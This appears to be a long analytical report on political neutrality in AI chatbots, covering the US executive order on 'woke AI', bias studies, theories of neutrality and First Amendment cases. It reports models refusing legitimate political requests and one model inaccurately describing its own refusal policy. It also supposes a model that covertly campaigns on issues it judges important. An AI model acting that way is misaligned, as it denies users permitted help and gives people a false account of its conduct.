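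Hagendorff (2025) goes much further in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless *must* lean left, and cites Fulay and colleagues in support. In his view, people on the far right more often reject expert consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, so an honest model will contradict them more often. That is a good argument about those subjects. A model could apply one standard to everyone and still correct one side more.

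But the argument doesn't fit the experiment very well. Many of the statements that the models scored were about what the government ought to do, and no scientific consensus establishes that family leave should be compulsory rather than voluntary. The argument also doesn't explain why truth-trained models preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty. The political lean looks more like a side effect of the truth training. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved, told MIT News that language models learn "entangled representations", so training for one task can bring out unintended biases. If he is right, a developer could try to remove the lean on questions of value without making the model less accurate about facts.

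### The order's list of suspect concepts

The White House created a more direct conflict between the two principles by naming particular ideas. Its description of DEI in AI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. But under the truth-seeking principle, models must prioritise "scientific inquiry".

Unconscious bias is partly a scientific topic. Psychologists try to measure it with timed sorting tasks, but disagree about how well the scores predict behavior. Systemic racism is a broader and more political term, but it includes claims that researchers can test, such as whether employers respond differently to matching job applications under typically Black and typically white names. An agency employee might ask a model whether unconscious-bias training works. A model trained to avoid the concept would answer badly, and the employee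 would miss the evidence against unconscious-bias training as well as the evidence for it.

The administration argues that its target is distortion. The White House wrote in the order that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". On this reading, a model may report the research on unconscious bias as long as it doesn't hide inconvenient results.

This reading makes the two principles compatible, and it is probably the best one. But it makes the list of concepts unnecessary, because a ban on distorting facts would already cover every case the White House describes as a problem. It would also cover distortions that favour the right, which the list doesn't mention. A cautious vendor that reads the list may decide that the safest model avoids the words on it.

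### The federal risk framework

The White House made a similar choice in its AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the order. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), as NIST now notes in an introduction to the framework on its website. The framework is voluntary. It advises organisations on which harms to look for and doesn't control what any model says.

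Removing references to misinformation from that advice seems inconsistent with demanding truthful models. Supporters could argue that officials may use the word for opinions they dislike, but that is a stronger reason to define the term more narrowly than to stop mentioning the risk that a model will spread falsehoods.

More than a year later, NIST has not released the new version. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as "being revised", and the online text still recommends prioritizing workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when managing AI risks. Meanwhile, NIST has worked on additions, including an April 2026 concept note on AI in critical infrastructure.

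In a related change that went further, the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, removed references to the dangers of political interference in science from their scientific integrity policies, as McKenzie (2026) reports in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*. These policies aren't about AI, but federal science is one of a truth-seeking model's main sources of evidence on subjects such as the climate.

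### When experts and sources lean

A conservative might agree that models should follow the evidence but still distrust the people who supply it. The worry is reasonable, because experts can share political assumptions and sometimes claim authority beyond their subject. An epidemiologist can estimate how much closing schools slowed an epidemic, but has no special authority on whether the benefit was worth the lost schooling.

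Hickok objects to the truth-seeking principle on more basic grounds, arguing that LLMs have no way to determine whether a claim is true and merely reflect how often different views appear in their data. This is too strong for current models, which can search for sources and check calculations. But when a model relies on what it learned in training, it may not reliably distinguish a common error from a fact.

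Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political sides, so a developer who insists on representing them equally may have to include worse material. A developer can instead have the model apply the same standard of evidence to every side, and check whether it does.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) shows what such a check might look for. It tested how models handled political questions containing false claims about German parties. GPT tended to reject false claims about the far-right AfD even when its knowledge of the relevant facts was weak, which suggests it was reacting to the party as well as to the evidence. Where GPT had firm and correct knowledge, though, it successfully handled 57% of false claims about the AfD and 52% of those about the left-wing party Die Linke. The difference may have more to do with how extreme the parties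 are than with left and right, and the paper is cautious about calling it political bias.

### Truth for facts, neutrality for values

The natural compromise is to apply truth-seeking to facts and neutrality to values. Stray and colleagues limit their definition of neutrality to values, so it covers, for example, whether to favour carbon taxes but not whether climate change is occurring. GSA's October clause partly follows this approach. It kept a duty about factual answers but dropped the ban on partisan judgments.

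Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, turned the idea into a working procedure for Forum AI, the group whose news study found that Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right. They interviewed experts from fields such as journalism, law and intelligence, and built a flowchart that first sorts each prompt by type and then applies a rule for that type:

- If the prompt contains a false premise or a pejorative description, the model should correct it without overcorrecting.
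- If the user asks what *should* happen, the model should present the positions without steering.
- If the user asks for one side's case, the model should make it, and refusing counts as a failure of neutrality.

Treating strongly and weakly supported claims as equals also counts as a failure, so the procedure rules out false balance. Two experts who applied it separately to about 160 answers had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed less about which way the biased answers leaned (0.65, just under the researchers' minimum of 0.67). These are decent results for such a disputed subject, but they show only that people can apply the rules consistently, not that the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues write that expert consensus "is not the same as objective truth" and that another panel might have set different standards.

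Facts and values are hardest to separate when a model has to choose which facts to mention. An answer on voter ID could cite only the drops in Kansas and Tennessee, or only the national study that found no effect. Either answer would be true but would help one side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) addresses this problem in systems that retrieve documents before answering. One of its remedies is to instruct the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally and to reflect the disagreement if the question is "genuinely contested". This helps with voter ID, but on the cause of global warming it works only if the model has already judged correctly that the question is not genuinely contested.

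Word choice also makes neutrality difficult. "Fetus" and "unborn child" can refer to the same thing, but each suggests an answer to the moral question, and a model discussing abortion has to use some term. Using both terms, or the user's own, is sensible but only approximately neutral.

Someone also has to decide how much evidence makes a fact settled, and that decision depends partly on values. A person who worries more about allowing a harmful chemical than about banning a safe one will support a ban on weaker evidence than a person with the opposite priorities. The model can help by stating how strong the evidence is and letting the user decide whether it is strong enough.

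Stray and colleagues suspect that their measure, equal approval from both sides, would also encourage accuracy on factual disputes, because each side would disapprove of false claims that hurt it. They haven't tested this. The measure wouldn't encourage accuracy where one side disapproves of a true answer, or where both sides believe the same falsehood.

A fact can also become a partisan issue without any change in the evidence. When Fulay and colleagues searched their science questions for political content, they flagged one that asked what was primarily to blame for recent global warming. The correct answer was "human actions". Removing such questions made sense in an experiment meant to isolate the effect of non-political facts, but a developer who removed them to make a product neutral would be deleting true answers because people argue about them.

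## Is neutrality a coherent target or a choice of values?

Even a developer who applies neutrality only to questions of value has to decide what a neutral answer to such a question is. Political philosophers have debated a similar problem about governments for decades. Liberals such as John Rawls and Charles Larmore held that a government shouldn't favour some ideas of a good life, such as a religious one, over others. Joseph Raz and other "perfectionists" replied that a government may encourage worthwhile ways of life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz also argued that strict neutrality is impossible.

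Neutrality should be easier for a chatbot than for a government. A government has to settle on some minimum wage, even if it is zero, whereas a chatbot can describe the dispute and leave it open. But liberal philosophers mostly asked governments to be neutral about religion and ways of life, and took sides on economic policy themselves. Meta and the White House want models to be neutral about most of politics, which is a bigger demand.

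### Neutral aims, procedures and effects

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim, of procedure and of effect. A state has a neutral aim if it does nothing intended to promote one view of how to live over another. Its procedures are neutral if people can justify them without relying on contested moral values. Its policies have neutral effects if they don't help one view gain followers at the expense of others. Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory, because he thought no state could avoid influencing which views people come to hold. For Larmore, a principle is neutral if its supporters can justify it without appealing to their own controversial views of the good life.

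*Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) adds neutrality of treatment, which is closer to what most people mean by a fair procedure. A state violates it when its policies accommodate some views more than others. Patten compares the state to a philanthropist who supports two projects. Giving each project the same amount of money is neutral treatment, even if one then does much better. A philanthropist who wanted neutral effects would instead give whatever amounts brought the projects closest to equal success.

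Patten thinks the other kinds of neutrality give the wrong answers. Neutrality of aim allows plain favouritism. Legislators who don't care whether a church's teachings are true might grant it special privileges because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, and their aim would still be neutral between religions. Neutrality of effect is too strict. Almost no policy satisfies it, since even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive.

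A chatbot can likewise be neutral in one way and not in another, as some invented examples show.

| Chatbot | Aim | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has no political goal, but its raters prefer left-wing essays, so the model writes those better | Neutral | Not neutral | Probably not neutral |
| The owner supports a tiny party and gives every party equal space, expecting this to help the tiny one | Not neutral | Neutral | Not neutral |
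| The model helps two campaigns equally well, but one of them uses it ten times as often | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral |
| The model gives extra help to whichever side is less persuasive, to keep the two level | Disputable | Not neutral | Neutral, if it works |

People who argue about AI neutrality often mean different kinds of neutrality. The White House's ban on *intentionally* encoded partisan judgments concerns aim, Anthropic's paired prompts measure treatment, and the persuasion experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues measured effect. So a developer who denies having any political aim and a critic who reports unequal treatment can both be right. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, describes the same confusion among philosophers. Critics of neutrality object that every political arrangement helps some ways of life more than others,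 and defenders reply that they only meant that the justifications for an arrangement should be neutral.

### Choosing the questions and the views

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. They draw partly on Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), which defends and extends Raz's argument about states. Some of their claims are much stronger than others.

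Someone has to decide which questions are open. Fisher and colleagues give "Should we have slavery?" as an example of a question with little or no debate, which a model can answer directly. But in a test of ten models, they also decided that questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed no balancing. The declaration includes rights to social security and medical care, and American parties disagree about how far the government should provide either. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective.

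A developer can replace such personal judgments with a published rule. For example, the LessWrong replication of the Washington Post's test used a fixed cut-off to drop fringe questions. Somebody still had to choose the cut-off, but anyone can see it and check that it applies to both parties.

Someone also has to choose which answers to an open question count. Iwasa illustrates this with a simple model in which people want different amounts of one good. If A wants −4 units and B wants 6, the state can be neutral by supplying 1 unit, which is 5 away from what each of them wants. But if C joins them and wants 1, supplying 1 favours C, and no other amount is equally far from all three.

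Iwasa adds that the state could get closer to neutrality by supplying an amount nobody wants, such as 1,000. This is true only if neutrality is measured by ratios. The distances would be 1,004, 994 and 999, which are within about 1% of each other, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served person would grow from 5 to 10.

Iwasa's model fits a chatbot that has to give a single answer, such as one word or a recommended vote. Supplying 1,000 is then roughly like refusing to answer, which disappoints everyone about equally. The model fits less well when a chatbot can describe what A, B and C each want. Iwasa's problem also arises from scarcity, because money a state spends on one purpose is not available for another. A chatbot can write an essay for one user without taking anything away from the next. But space in each answer is limited, so the chatbot still has to leave out most of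 the views people hold.

Wording is a further choice, since "living wage" and "wage controls" suggest different conclusions. A developer can at least test wordings on readers from both sides. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, the two groups gave almost equal approval to answers that argued for both sides.

### Choosing the population

A political midpoint always depends on whose views are counted. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of Americans favoured raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. In 2015 the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of leading economists whether a $15 minimum would substantially reduce employment among low-paid workers. About a quarter agreed, about a quarter disagreed, and most of the rest were uncertain. A model that took the public as its baseline would lean towards the increase, while one that took economists would emphasise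 the uncertainty about job losses.

The differences between countries can be much larger. In 2019, Pew found that 72% of Americans thought society should accept homosexuality, compared with 94% of Swedes and 7% of Nigerians. A position halfway between the American parties on gay rights would look conservative in Sweden and radical in Nigeria.

A model can also seem balanced by one country's standards and fail by international ones. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in five places that punish such criticism, including China and Saudi Arabia, and five that don't, including Chile and the United States. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places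 and 14% of those about the freer ones. The researchers sent every request from Australia, which was not one of the ten places.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well in Anthropic's mostly American test of even-handedness, refused 59% of requests about the restrictive places and 16% of the other requests. It wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal about Xi, it claimed it couldn't do this for "any other political leader" either. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group.

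The models produced less criticism of governments that punish it, and the Board could not determine why. Sympathy for repressive governments is an unlikely cause, because when the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. Some refusals mentioned the danger to protesters. The Board's baseline was international human rights law, which protects political criticism everywhere. That choice is defensible but not neutral, because it favors a free press over censorship.

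### Refusing to answer

Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position also favours someone, usually the stronger side. Iwasa recounts an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father for support in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win.

In Raz's example, Uruguay has no ties to either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but it could supply something useful to both that only one of them lacks. Whether withholding it would hinder that country depends on the baseline, and Raz thought there were no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what the warring countries could reasonably expect from outsiders. Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations vary with people's assumptions.

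Chatbots are an easier case than Uruguay because their handling of comparable requests provides a natural baseline. If a model writes a persuasive essay for one party's tax plan but refuses to write one for the other's, the refusal hinders the other party. If it refuses all partisan essays, it treats the parties alike, although the stronger one may still benefit. Montefiore's example is therefore a good argument against neutral effects but not against neutral treatment.

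### Reasons for neutrality, and ways to check it

The decision to be neutral also rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who wrote, "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification." Patten accepts this but denies that it matters. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning people can adopt it for reasons that are not neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. A company might build a neutral chatbot because it values tolerance or wants customers from both parties, and the chatbot could still treat both sides equally in either case.

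Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could tell whether a system was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know its developer's intent. But outsiders can measure how a system treats different political views without knowing its consequences or its developer's intent. The paper's technical objections are that training data and human raters have biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer. Both are true, but they concern how close to neutral a model can get. By Anthropic's measure, Claude Mythos 5.1 falls just short of perfect even-handedness and Llama 4 falls far short.

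The impossibility argument therefore rules out neutral effects and neutrality towards every view that anyone holds. It doesn't show that neutral treatment is incoherent once a developer has stated which issues, views and population it covers. Those choices depend on values, so the claim that a model is neutral is incomplete unless the developer states them.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

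Fisher and colleagues recommend that developers still try to approximate neutrality, using practical rules that achieve part of what full neutrality would require. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, by contrast, takes Raz to have argued that a state cannot even approximate neutrality. Raz's title for that part of the book, "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", does not rule out a looser kind.

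The paper describes eight approximations of neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and one to all the AI systems in use. Fisher and colleagues judge each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, or how much control users have over the information they get. No approximation does well on all five.

| Applies to | Approximation | What it involves | What it does poorly on |
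|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to respond | Usefulness, user agency |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information but doesn't answer directly | Clarity, user agency |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model gives a one-sided answer and labels it as such | Safety, fairness |
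| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats different users and comparable topics alike | User agency |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model adopts each user's own political lean | Safety, fairness |
| One system | System transparency | The developer describes the system's overall lean | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among systems with different leans | Safety, clarity |

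It is hard for a model to stay neutral by avoiding a question. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, a model could reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18, which takes no side but doesn't answer the question. If it states the current share instead, some users may take the figure as an endorsement.

A developer can use different approximations for different questions. In the paper's example flowchart, the model responds to a request for an opinion on gun control with a balanced overview, because a few common views cover most of the debate. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for that, so the model avoids the question or gives partial information. A user who tells the model to respond as a Republican gets a labeled, one-sided answer.

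Uniform neutrality does well on everything except user agency. Fisher and colleagues define it as

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

where *M*(*x*) is the model's output for a prompt *x*, and *K* and *L* are two sets of information about the user or the topic. If *K* and *L* describe a liberal and a conservative user, both should get much the same answer. If they describe two presidents, the model should express similar sentiment about both. A model that gives every user the same left-leaning answer passes the comparison between users, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer needs the comparison between topics as well.

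Reflective neutrality takes its name from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. A chatbot that adopted its user's politics would go further than these therapists by supplying new arguments for the user's views, so calling it neutral stretches the word a long way. OpenAI's specification rules out this behavior by default.

For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label". It would show a system's lean on different kinds of issues, such as economic and social ones, and list likely sources of bias, including the training data and the raters. Each country and language would have its own label. Users would learn much more from this label than from a system prompt, which can be sufficient disclosure under the White House's order. But Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a model's bias can influence people's political decisions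 even when people know about the bias.

Their formula for diversity is weaker. It counts a collection of AI systems as neutral if the variance of the systems' answers, a standard measure of spread, exceeds some threshold. If five chatbots answer at −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10 on a scale from left to right, the variance is 50. If four answer at −10 and one at 10, the variance is 64, so the lopsided collection counts as more diverse than the balanced one. A better measure would also take into account where the answers are centred and how many people use each system.

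### One question, four answers

Suppose a user asks whether the federal minimum wage should rise. The answers below are invented, but each follows one of the approximations.

| Approximation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't help with political questions. |
| Reasonable pluralism | Supporters want to raise the pay of poor workers, whose wages may not keep up with prices. Opponents expect some employers to cut jobs or hours. Economists disagree about how many jobs a large increase would cost. |
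| Output transparency | Yes, because full-time workers should earn enough to live on. This is a view more common on the left. |
| Reflective neutrality | To a user who has praised trade unions: Yes, workers need more bargaining power. To a user who has complained about staff costs: No, small firms can't afford it. |

The refusal favours whatever will happen if nobody is persuaded. At the federal level, that is the existing minimum wage, because raising it requires a new law. In a state that has already scheduled annual increases, the refusal favours those increases. It also favours people who can easily find the arguments elsewhere.

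The pluralist answer favours the two familiar sides and leaves out people who would abolish the minimum wage and those who would rather top up low pay through the tax system. It also gives opponents of an increase half the space, although they are a minority of the public. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the aim is to represent opinion or to help a user reason.

The labelled answer favours supporters of the increase, and the label only partly offsets this because people can be influenced by a bias even when they know about it. Reflective answers favour what each user already thinks. Across all users, they also reproduce the majority view, so if 62% of users wanted an increase, about 62% would get an argument for one.

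The pluralist answer is the best of these for a user who hasn't decided, because it provides arguments to work with. A user who has to write a speech by noon would be better off with the labelled answer.

### Neutrality as partisanship under another name

Some critics think developers shouldn't aim for neutrality, because the word disguises a political choice. Brookings accuses the White House of pressing companies to bring their products closer to conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality".

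The argument holds even if everyone acts in good faith. Whoever defines neutrality has to say where the centre is, and people tend to place it near their own views. Moderate opinions are political positions too. Communitarian philosophers similarly complained that liberal states favoured individualistic ways of life. Likewise, a chatbot that lays out the options and leaves the choice to the user suits people who see morality as a personal choice better than people who think God has settled the question.

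However, critics also need a standard of equal treatment to expose disguised partisanship. The objection that the order's list of suspect concepts is one-sided depends on the fact that it omits comparable ideas on the right. An explicit test can also produce results that are unfavorable to its developer, as when Anthropic's test ranked models from Google and xAI above Claude. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, argued that the communitarian complaint misread liberal theory, though he thought it raised important questions about the state and culture. The charge of partisanship is a strong objection to particular definitions of neutrality, but not to every attempt to define it.

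### Neutrality as respect for people who disagree

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Larmore defended neutrality on moral grounds. He held that people can think and act on reasons, and that respecting them means justifying political principles in terms they can accept. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, so a state that relies on one disputed view fails to respect those who reject it. By the same argument, a chatbot that serves people of every political view should not use its position to win them over to one.

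The best reply is that respecting people is different from respecting their opinions. A friend who explains why you are wrong about abortion treats you as a rational person who can change your mind when you hear good reasons, arguably more so than a friend who politely describes both sides. Martha Nussbaum answers that some convictions are so deeply part of people's search for meaning that a government that denigrates those convictions treats the people who hold them as less than equal.

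Nussbaum's answer supports neutrality more strongly on some issues than on others. The encyclopedia distinguishes commitments that make up a person's identity from peripheral ones. Views on abortion and religion are part of many people's identity, while few build theirs around a particular minimum wage. On this argument, it would be less wrong for a model to offer a view on the minimum wage than on abortion.

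The comparison with a friend also has limits. You can argue with a friend, and your other friends will offer different views. A popular chatbot may give the same opinion to millions of people who never hear each other's conversations. In that respect it is more like a government than a friend, so its developer has a stronger reason for restraint.

Patten instead bases neutrality on fairness. People should have a fair opportunity to live by their own values, so a state has a reason to accommodate rival values equally. This reason is weighty, but other considerations can outweigh it, and it doesn't extend to views that would deny other people the same opportunity. A model that followed Patten could give both sides equal treatment on school vouchers but not on whether to take the vote away from a religious minority.

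### Open and plural viewpoints

A third group would rather have several honest viewpoints than a single, supposedly neutral one. If every system reflects some choice of values, users are better off knowing what those values are and having alternatives. Fisher and colleagues trace the idea to Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who is associated with the "marketplace of ideas", where the best ideas win through competition. Newspapers have long worked this way, since individual papers take sides and readers can compare them.

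Taylor Sorensen, one of the researchers who worked with Fisher, led a 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to serve people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of pluralistic model:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It takes its name from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society considers acceptable.
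- A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 62% of Americans favour a $15 minimum wage, it says yes in about 62% of its replies.

The distributional model would suit a researcher simulating a survey, but it would be a poor adviser, because two people who asked the same question could get opposite advice by chance. The Overton model is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already want by default, and steerability is what OpenAI means by keeping the user in control. Pluralism is therefore often a way to pursue neutrality, and the two conflict mainly over models that a company builds to favour one side.

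Such models may not serve their users well. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so many users would pick a model that agrees with them and never compare it with one that doesn't. A market can also offer less variety than the models' labels suggest. Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social. It cited sources with a conservative slant, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes Brookings used. Gab's Arya gave mostly conservative answers, but it changed 42.5% of its answers when the researchers repeated their questions.

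These problems suggest that partisan chatbots are a poor substitute for a general-purpose one that treats people of different views equally, particularly while a few companies supply most of the models people use. They don't justify banning partisan models, just as dull or unreliable newspapers don't justify banning the partisan press.

### Neutrality among alignment targets

The case for neutrality also depends on the alignment target, which is whatever a developer trains a model to serve. Under intent alignment, the target is what the user wants. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. On contested questions, such a model follows the user's judgment. It does its best to help both a union organiser who argues for a higher minimum wage and a restaurant owner who argues against one.

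Raz called neutrality "principled" when someone helps both sides equally for the sake of equality, and a "by-product" when equal help results from some other aim. A model with perfect intent alignment would be neutral as a by-product. But this works only when users know what they want. Someone who asks whether the minimum wage should rise may want a straight answer, in which case a balanced summary doesn't follow their intent. The developer also has to decide whose intent counts. If a union deploys a chatbot and instructs it to argue for an increase, a member of the public who wants both sides will not get them.

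Under value alignment, a model acts on good values, which can include restraint on contested political questions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes roughly this approach. The model is then neutral on principle, but it has to weigh neutrality against other values such as honesty and preventing harm. If it decides that an issue is too important for restraint, it may start to campaign, and its users may not notice. A developer can reduce this risk by making restraint a firm default, which brings the model closer to following a rule than to weighing values.

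A mandate imposes a government's definition of neutrality on both intent-aligned and value-aligned models. It limits which of the user's wishes an intent-aligned model may follow, and it fixes the meaning of one value that a value-aligned model would otherwise balance against the rest. Suppose an economist at a federal agency asks for the strongest case against raising the minimum wage. An intent-aligned model would write it, and so would a model that values even-handedness, because it would also argue the opposite case if asked. The Energy Department's clause permits this answer, but under GSA's March draft it might have counted against the vendor.

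## May a government set this standard, and whom does it reach?

In the United States, the First Amendment is the main legal limit on a government that wants neutral AI models. It bars the government from suppressing private speech or dictating what private speakers say. A law requiring every chatbot in the country to be politically neutral would probably be unconstitutional. Executive Order 14319 is harder to judge because it covers only what federal agencies buy, and a government has wide freedom to choose its purchases. But it may not use a contract to punish or control what a supplier says outside that contract.

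### Four precedents

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government forbid federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. The majority reasoned that a government may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative. For example, Congress could fund a programme to promote democracy abroad without funding one to promote communism. Clinic staff could still discuss abortion in separate work the government did not fund.

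In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups taking federal money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A group can't hold that belief only while it spends federal money, so the condition also controlled what the group said with its own money. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the funded program. He conceded that the line is not always clear.

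In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressured insurers and banks to drop it because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise an opinion, but they may not threaten companies to suppress it.

The closest case to the dispute over AI is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social networks remove and rank posts, mainly because legislators thought the networks were suppressing conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for fuller analysis, but the majority wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, and that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

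None of the four cases involved a chatbot, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses a view when it leaves its choices to an AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a case, declined to treat the Character.AI chatbot's output as speech. A developer probably has a stronger claim to protection for its own decisions, such as the values it writes into a specification, than for any single reply.

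### Applying them to the order

The government's best argument is that agencies are choosing tools for their own work. An agency that hires a firm to write a leaflet about passports may insist that it contain no politics, and a chatbot that answers questions about passports does the same job. The order doesn't make a company profess a belief or stop it selling a different model to other customers. Even a one-sided purchasing rule may be lawful under *Rust*, since a government may favour a viewpoint in work it pays for. MLex, a regulatory news service, expects the order to raise First Amendment issues but notes that the government is entitled to send a message through its spending.

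In reply, critics can cite *Alliance for Open Society* and *Moody*. The order's principles cover how a developer builds a model, and a company that trains one model for all its customers can't follow them only in its federal work, so the condition would also shape what the public reads. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Jewish World Review, said the order isn't neutral because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. He thought the risk of a First Amendment challenge depended on how agencies carried the order out. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* called the policy top-down censorship that violates the First Amendment.

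A court would therefore need to know whether a supplier can separate the government's version from the public's. The order resembles the funding rule in *Rust* if a system prompt used only for federal customers is enough to comply, but it looks more like the pledge in *Alliance for Open Society* if a supplier has to retrain its only model. Federal agencies have bought both government-only and commercial models. Anthropic built separate Claude Gov models for national security users, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

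The order would probably survive a challenge to its text as a whole, because it covers only purchases and has an exception for disclosed judgments. GSA's draft of March 2026 lacked that exception and would have been easier to challenge. A particular decision under the order could still be unconstitutional, for example if an agency rejected an accurate model because its developer had criticised the president.

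By the same reasoning, if a president may limit agencies to buying models that avoid "ideological dogmas such as DEI", a future president could probably limit them to models that pass a test for racial equity.

### No lawsuit over the order itself

Nobody appears to have sued over Executive Order 14319 by early December 2026, although people questioned almost immediately whether it was constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who asked within weeks whether the order was a lawful use of the government's purchasing power. Senator Edward Markey urged companies to fight the order and not become "a pawn in Trump's effort to eliminate dissent", according to *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*.

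Companies had little reason to follow Markey's advice. A company that sues must show that the order harmed it or soon will, and no agency is known to have rejected a model for its politics. A company can meet OMB's minimum requirements with a few documents, which is much cheaper than suing a large customer. Google and Microsoft had said nothing publicly about the order when MarketBeat carried an early report on it.

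A ruling on a different order may indicate how judges would respond. In March 2026 Trump told federal contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., sued (Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*). In a challenge by other groups, a federal judge in Maryland refused on 14 October to block the order, finding that the groups had not shown it was likely to violate free speech (Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*). That ruling helps the government a little, but the contractor order concerns company conduct, such as hiring, and a court might be stricter about a rule on a model's output.

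### The Anthropic cases

The main court fight between an AI developer and the administration began over limits on military and surveillance use, not over the neutrality rule. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused.

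On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. He later issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public argument about AI safety was protected, that the sanctions would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for them. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way if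 Anthropic had stayed silent. Lin decided that the government had not shown this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the government praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance, and officials first mentioned a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

Lin used *Vullo* to reject the government's claim that a contract dispute involves no speech. She also distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power as a sovereign. Courts give the government more leeway when it ends a contract or declines to award one, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. But here the government had imposed a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott that reached private business unrelated to the military. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president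 would be unconstitutional, the lawyer was reluctant to answer.

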